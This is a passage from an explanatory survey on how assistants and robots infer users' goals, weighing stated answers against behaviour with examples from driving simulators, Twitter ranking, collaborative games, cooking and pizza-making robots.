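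"I don't know" was an accurate answer to the chatbot's question. An assistant that models the user's goal as hidden but fixed would treat that answer as a failure to communicate and might ask again. Kim and colleagues instead model the goal as a tree that branches from broad wishes into more specific ones. A user who wants a poem about an animal may discover that they want it to be about a pet, and then about a cat. They can ask only for what they have already discovered. They discover the next wish when the assistant shows them an example of it or asks about it specifically, and a few examples or questions that come close can also help.

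The researchers used this model to simulate users and trained two small language models to help them. An assistant received 1 point for each newly discovered wish and lost up to 1 point for writing too much. In creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2 out of 100 for discovering wishes. Without this training, the same model scored 39.0 when instructed to help users discover what they wanted. The same instruction made Llama-3.1-8B slightly worse, because it asked open questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. That result depends on how the researchers built the simulated users, so it doesn't show how often real people can't answer such questions.

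#### The study with real writers

Seventy-five people then wrote a story, poem or essay with the trained assistant, the original model, or the original model with the instruction. The researchers assigned them at random and asked them to rate the interaction out of 10 at the end. In the group with the trained assistant, 84% gave a rating of 8 or higher, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the model with the instruction. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. The trained assistant reached high ratings earlier in the conversation, and some participants felt it had anticipated what they wanted. Others found its options overwhelming or too similar.

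Kim and colleagues also checked whether people reversed their wishes, which their model doesn't allow. They found a real reversal in only 4 of the 75 conversations, such as a switch from fantasy to something "grounded in reality". A language model picked out the likely cases for people to check, so the search may have missed some. The tasks also took only about 15 minutes on average, while people planning a house or a career have much longer to change their minds.

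It is harder to know whether the writers discovered a wish or formed it because of the options they saw. If an assistant offers three settings for a story and the user picks the cyberpunk one, they may say they had wanted it all along. If a different assistant had offered a desert and a lighthouse, the user might have said the same about the lighthouse. The paper assumes that an assistant can only bring out wishes the user is already inclined towards, but acknowledges that the assistant may have more influence in practice. Satisfaction ratings can't distinguish discovered wishes from newly formed ones, because people may be happy with either. A researcher could show similar users different sets of options and see whether they end up wanting similar things.

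### Questions that could test each model

A useful question asks about something the user can notice or a choice they can imagine, and some possible behaviour has to count against the answer. The examples below are proposals based on the cases in the preceding sections, and researchers have tested few of them directly:

| User model | Hidden quantity | Question for the user | Behaviour that could contradict the answer |
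|---|---|---|---|
| Intent model | Current goal | "Are you reaching for the mug?" | After someone moves the mug, the user steers to the glass |
| Intent model with a changing list | A goal that is still forming | "Is one of these drafts close to what you want?" | The user picks a draft, then asks for changes that remove everything distinctive about it |
| Noisily rational model | Reward weights | "Would you wait six more steps to spill three drops fewer?" | The user says yes but takes the quick route on most trips |
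| Noisily rational model | Reliability (β) | "How often do you push the wrong way?" | The user makes many more wrong pushes than they said when fetching a named object |
| Bradley–Terry model | What the score counts | "Did you judge only what happened in the clip?" | The user says yes but, when the rewards are equal, keeps choosing the clip that ends nearer the glass |
| Any model of a user working with a robot | Beliefs about the machine | "Can the arm get through this gap?" | The user says yes but takes over before every gap |
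| Behaviour cloning | Habits | "Which side of the vase do you usually pass?" | The log shows the other side on most trips |
| Pairwise model without scores | The probability of each choice | "Which of these two summaries do you prefer?" | The user usually picks the other one when the same pair comes up again |
| Empowerment | None for the goal, but the method assumes that more options help | "Do you want all of these objects within reach?" | The user says yes but keeps clearing away everything except the mug |
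| Norms and reasons | The reason behind a choice | "Would you tell this story if the patient agreed?" | The doctor says yes but stays silent after the patient agrees |

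## What to do when answers and behaviour disagree

Suppose the user says "I want the glass" and then pushes left, towards the mug. The system needs a way to weigh the words against the push to decide where to move the arm. Researchers have measured similar disagreements in driving, on social media and in games, and the causes seem to differ.

### Drivers who prefer a calmer car

Engineers have often assumed that a self-driving car should copy its owner's driving style. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students, who first drove a course in a simulator. They came back later as passengers and rode through four of the same traffic situations in four driving styles: a defensive one, an aggressive one, another participant's, and a recording of their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was their own,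 and changed the scenery to disguise it.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a driving style other than their own in at least one situation, and on average people preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). In each situation, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own driving. The style people preferred correlated at 0.86 with how defensive they thought they were, but at only 0.40 with how they had driven. One passenger, riding in a car that copied their own driving, complained that it left more room than they would have.

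If a designer asked these people whether the car should drive as they do, many would probably say yes. But a car designed to follow that answer, or trained on their driving, would be too aggressive for them. Their ratings after riding in each car are better evidence of what they want. However, people may have called a style their own because they liked it. The study was also small, the simulator gave no sense of motion, and the statistical test counted each person's four situations separately, which probably overstates the certainty.

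The driving and the ratings don't necessarily conflict, because someone can enjoy driving fast and dislike being driven fast. A designer should check that the answer and the behaviour concern the same situation before deciding which to trust.

### Tweets that people read but don't want

Many social media platforms rank posts by engagement, predicting what a user will share, reply to or linger over. In effect, they treat these actions as evidence of what the user wants to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 users in the United States, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed each user these tweets in random order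 and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one.

The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
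| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but the first is tiny. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. Users' behaviour therefore favoured the ranking, while their answers hardly favoured it overall and went against its choice of political tweets. But the time measurements came from other users, so the study doesn't show that the same person lingers over a tweet and then says they don't want it.

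Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking. A platform that followed people's answers might therefore show them fewer opposing views, although the pool of roughly 20 tweets may have contained few polite ones from the other side.

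### A high-scoring partner that few people chose

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play a game in which a person and an AI partner collect points by catching moving targets, aiming for the highest possible team score. Participants played with two of five AI partners and chose the one they preferred, once with few targets on the screen and once with many, in either order.

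One partner, called Ignorant, planned its own best route without considering which target the person was chasing. With at most five targets, its teams scored highest, but people chose it in only 20% of comparisons. With up to 15 targets, they chose it in 23%. Another partner, called Omit, avoided any target the person was already heading for. Its teams scored about as well as Ignorant's, and people chose it in 65% of comparisons with at most five targets and 62% with up to 15.

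People tended to prefer partners whose scores were close to their own, and they disliked partners that took their targets when targets were scarce. A statistical model based on scores and similar measurements predicted 62% of held-out choices. A model based on participants' ratings, such as whether the partner felt like a teammate, predicted 81% to 84%. The ratings had an advantage because people gave them at about the same time as they chose, and both may reflect how much they liked the partner overall.

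The researchers set a high team score as the goal, but participants evidently also wanted to contribute. The joystick users who gave a faster robot arm no better ratings may have had a similar reason. In cases like these, people's choices are informative because the stated goal leaves out something they care about.

### Lapses and careless answers

When a person's answer and action concern the same thing but conflict, there are two main interpretations. The answer may be their considered view and the action a lapse, or the action may show what they want and the answer may be careless.

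In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled users who lapse, making choices in the moment that are inconsistent with what they want, while the platform measures only their engagement. In this model, users can make long visits that they get very little out of, and a platform can become steadily more engaging until users suddenly quit.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first post a user reads is worth 3 to them, and each further post costs them 0.5 in wasted time. They would like to stop after one, but after every post there is a probability q that they read another without thinking. They then read 1 / (1 − q) posts on average:

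| q | Posts per visit | Value of the visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −1.5 |

As q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, engagement more than doubles, but the user gets less out of each visit. At 0.9 a visit does more harm than good, so a user who can foresee this deletes the app and engagement falls to zero. If the platform had improved its posts instead, engagement and value could have risen together. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise find that some ways of increasing engagement make users happier and others make them less happy.

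Answers can be careless too. Someone may tell a film service that they want documentaries because it sounds good, then watch comedies every evening and enjoy them. If the service treated the comedies as lapses, it would keep recommending documentaries the person doesn't want to watch.

One answer and one action can't show which interpretation is right, but further evidence can:

| If the action was a lapse | If the answer was careless |
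|---|---|
| The person gives the same answer on different days and in different wordings | The answer changes when someone asks again |
| They act differently when they have time to think | They act the same way when they have time to think |
| They regret the action later | They are still happy with it later |
| They try to stop themselves from doing it again | They turn down help to stop |

The last row comes closest to a test that uses only behaviour. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, studies an economic theory by Gul and Pesendorfer in which a person first decides which options to keep available and later chooses among them under temptation. Someone who never feels tempted gains nothing by removing options. So if a person eats biscuits whenever there are some in the house but chooses not to keep any there, that choice shows they would rather not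 eat them.

Milli shows that a system can't work out what such a person wanted beforehand from their later choices alone, because it would see only that they eat biscuits. It can recover their earlier preferences by asking them to compare sets of options, such as a cupboard with biscuits and one without. The number of comparisons it needs grows a little faster than the square of the number of items, or much more slowly if an approximate answer is enough.

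Careless answers would not easily explain why people in the Twitter study rated the engagement-ranked political tweets lower. Participants judged about 20 tweets each and may have got tired, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. But the tweets from the two timelines were mixed, so random carelessness would have affected both and made their ratings more alike. A wish to give respectable answers might explain the lower ratings, because people may not want to admit that they enjoy angry tweets.

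### Combining words and actions in one posterior

A system doesn't have to choose between words and actions. It can treat both as evidence that is sometimes wrong, and multiply their likelihoods.

In the earlier example, the user says "the glass" and pushes left once. With β = 1, the push favours the mug by odds of 7.4 to 1. If people name the right object 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time, the statement favours the glass by 19 to 1. Starting from equal priors, the odds of the glass are 19 / 7.4, or about 2.6 to 1, which gives it a probability of 0.72. The system should treat the glass as more likely, but not certain.

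Each further push to the left divides those odds by 7.4 again. After three pushes, the mug has a probability of 0.96. But with β = 0.25, each push divides the odds by only 1.6, and after the same three pushes the glass is still at 0.81. The assumed reliability of the statement matters just as much:

| Left pushes | β | How often such statements are right | Probability of the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
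| 1 | 1 | 95% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1 | 95% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 95% | 0.81 |

The result therefore depends on how reliable the user's behaviour and statements are, and a designer has to check both. They can estimate β from trips to a named object, as before, and check the statements by delivering whatever the user asks for and counting how often the user sends it back. Neither estimate will be exact. If 19 out of 20 statements are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 99.9%, a range wide enough to reverse the conclusion after either one push or three.

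On a large platform, nobody can test every kind of behaviour like this. Milli suggests trusting one strong signal, such as a click on "don't show me this", and using it to learn what the other signals mean. If people linger as long over posts they reject as over other posts, lingering is no evidence that they value a post. The thesis applies this method to millions of Twitter users. The method still assumes that the strong signal is reliable, and the thesis checks the results only qualitatively.

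#### When neither explanation fits

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be. Someone who has confused the two objects will push the wrong way every time, so their third push adds little evidence to the first. The user may also have changed their mind after speaking, in which case the pushes should count for more.

A strong disagreement can also suggest that the system has left out a possibility. With β = 1, the probability of saying "the glass" and then pushing left three times is only 0.034 for a user who wants the mug and 0.0016 for a user who wants the glass. Both are low, so the system should consider other explanations.

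Suppose the system also allows a 5% chance that the user wants the glass but has to go left first to get around an obstacle. Such a user would say "the glass" and push left three times with a probability of about 0.65. After the three pushes, the obstacle explanation has a probability of 0.66, compared with 0.33 for the mug, even though it started out far less likely. With only the two simple explanations, the system would have given the mug a probability of 0.96.

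### When a question is worth the interruption

The assistant can also ask the user. A question is worth asking if its expected benefit outweighs the interruption, and that benefit depends on whether an answer could change what the assistant does.

Suppose fetching the wrong object wastes 20 steps, and the user's answers are right 95% of the time. After one left push with β = 1, the system would fetch the mug and be wrong 12% of the time, losing 2.4 steps on average. If it asks and follows the answer, it is wrong 5% of the time and loses 1 step on average. Asking saves 1.4 steps, so if the user minds the interruption less than losing 1.4 steps, the system should ask.

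| Situation | Chance of the wrong object without asking | Chance after asking | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One left push, β = 1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| Two left pushes, β = 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| One left push, β = 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 6.6 |
| One left push, β = 1, after the user has said "the glass" | 0.28 | 0.05 | 4.6 |

After two pushes, the question is useless, because even if the user said "the glass", the mug would still be more likely and the system would fetch it anyway. Questions are more useful with a clumsy user, whose pushes reveal less. They are also more useful when the user's words and actions have already conflicted, provided the second answer doesn't repeat the mistake in the first. A better second question might mention the conflict: "You said the glass, but you're heading for the mug. Which one do you want?"

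#### Asking a cook about the sauce

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) builds these ideas into BALI, a system for cooking with a robot. The person says something vague, such as "I want a quick Italian dinner", and starts to boil water. A language model proposes dishes that fit both the words and the actions so far, and scores them. The robot plans a few steps ahead and takes the step that best supports the likely dishes. If several kinds of pasta remain possible, it might ask whether the person wants red or white sauce.

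To decide when to ask, BALI measures its uncertainty with the entropy H, which is zero if it is sure of one dish and highest if all the dishes are equally likely. It asks when

H > C × ln(number of possible dishes)

where C is the cost of interrupting. C is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot doesn't ask several questions in a row. In the arm example, one left push leaves H at 0.37, and ln 2 is 0.69. The system would therefore ask once C had fallen below about 0.53.

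BALI then picks the question with the largest expected reduction in entropy. If four dishes are equally likely, a question that separates them into two pairs is better than one that has the same answer for all four. However, the rule for when to ask depends only on how uncertain the robot is, not on whether the answer would change its next step. If every possible dish needs boiling water, the robot could boil the water first and ask later.

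The researchers tested BALI in 967 simulated sessions covering 30 recipes, which the robot didn't know in advance. GOOD, the system by Ma and colleagues that infers goals from conversation, was one of the comparisons. These are the results with a small language model:

| Method | Share of steps with the right dish ranked first | Mistakes per session |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given the stated preferences | 56.4% | 13.1 |
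| GOOD | 56.7% | 13.4 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 11.8 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions | 75.2% | 4.1 |

BALI asked about two questions per session, which accounted for most of its gain in accuracy. Without them, it named the right dish only slightly more often than the language-based methods, but it made far fewer mistakes. Some of this drop in mistakes probably came from better planning rather than a better estimate of the goal. A larger language model raised accuracy to 78.9% and cut mistakes to 3.1.

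The simulated cooks made no mistakes, and their stated preferences always fitted the recipe they were making. The test therefore showed that words and actions can complement each other, but it included no real conflict between them. Only three real people tried the system, all from the research group, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computing time at each step.

#### Asking about what a demonstration left out

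People can show a robot one thing well and neglect another. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee might carefully keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. If they later say the arm should keep its distance from people, their answer conflicts with their demonstrations. The answer then deserves more trust than the demonstrations, but only about distance from people.

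*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this idea to choose comparisons. Merker and colleagues had already shown how a robot can detect from the demonstrations which features the person neglected. The new method keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, such as the laptop, and discards what it inferred about the neglected ones. It also assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, hardly matter.

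The robot then asks the person to compare two movements, which it picks so that the answer is expected to provide the most information about the reward. Suppose it assigns equal probability to the person wanting it close or far away, and expects their choice to match that preference with probability 0.88. Comparing movements that differ only in this distance provides about 0.47 bits of information, while comparing movements that differ only in a feature the robot is already sure about provides none.

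The robot also tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it. When it interprets their answer, it sets β to zero for every other feature because it assumes the person ignored those features.

In simulation, the new starting point improved the robot's performance by 13.0% over the standard method after five comparisons. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in one test setting. Twelve people then tried the method with and without the new starting point, and with and without the explanations. Each feature improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001), and the two together worked better than either alone. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload, but people didn't significantly prefer the versions that had them.

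Some participants felt constrained. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing all the features themselves. In simulations where the person had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. Answers based only on the distance to the person can't show how to trade it off against the distance to the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot becomes more certain.

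In the user study, the researchers told the robot which feature had been neglected and told participants what the arm should do. The study therefore shows that people can convey a given objective more efficiently with better questions. It doesn't test what the robot should do if it misjudges which features participants neglected, or if participants don't know how close is too close.

### Reading people's own work as feedback

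Even good questions take time to answer, and people who are busy with a task may stop answering them. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that therefore also learns from everything the person does in the task, as well as from button presses that approve or reject the robot's actions. In its pizza-making task, the robot passes ingredients to the person, who assembles the pizza. The person may want the cheese on before the sauce, or no more than two ingredients on the workspace at once. If both cheese and sauce are within reach and they add the cheese first, the system treats this as a noisily rational choice of cheese over sauce.

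Actions and button presses each have their own β. Suppose the person adds the cheese first but later approves when the robot passes the sauce first, and the preferred order is worth 2 more in both cases. If β is 1 for both, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and leave each order with a probability of 0.5. If β is still 1 for actions but only 0.25 for presses, because the person presses buttons without much thought, cheese first has a probability of 0.82.

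In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the average error in the estimated preferences was 0.15 with both kinds of feedback, 0.25 with buttons alone and 0.24 with actions alone. The error rose significantly when the system assumed the wrong β for the person's actions.

With 21 real people, the advantage was much less clear. The researchers estimated each person's two β values from a practice pizza and then used the data from three more:

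| Feedback | Error in the estimated preferences | Robot actions that would conflict with the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.85 | 36% |
| Actions only | 0.91 | 33% |
| Buttons only | 1.01 | 47% |

The overall difference in error was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). People's actions seem to have been at least as informative as their button presses, and adding the presses brought no clear benefit. The participants had picked their preferences from a list before they started, so the researchers knew the right answer but couldn't test preferences people brought with them.

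The method assumes that the same preferences govern what people do and what they want the robot to do. This assumption is reasonable for someone who always wants the cheese on first, but it would have failed for many of the drivers in the simulator, who wanted the car to drive differently from how they drove themselves.
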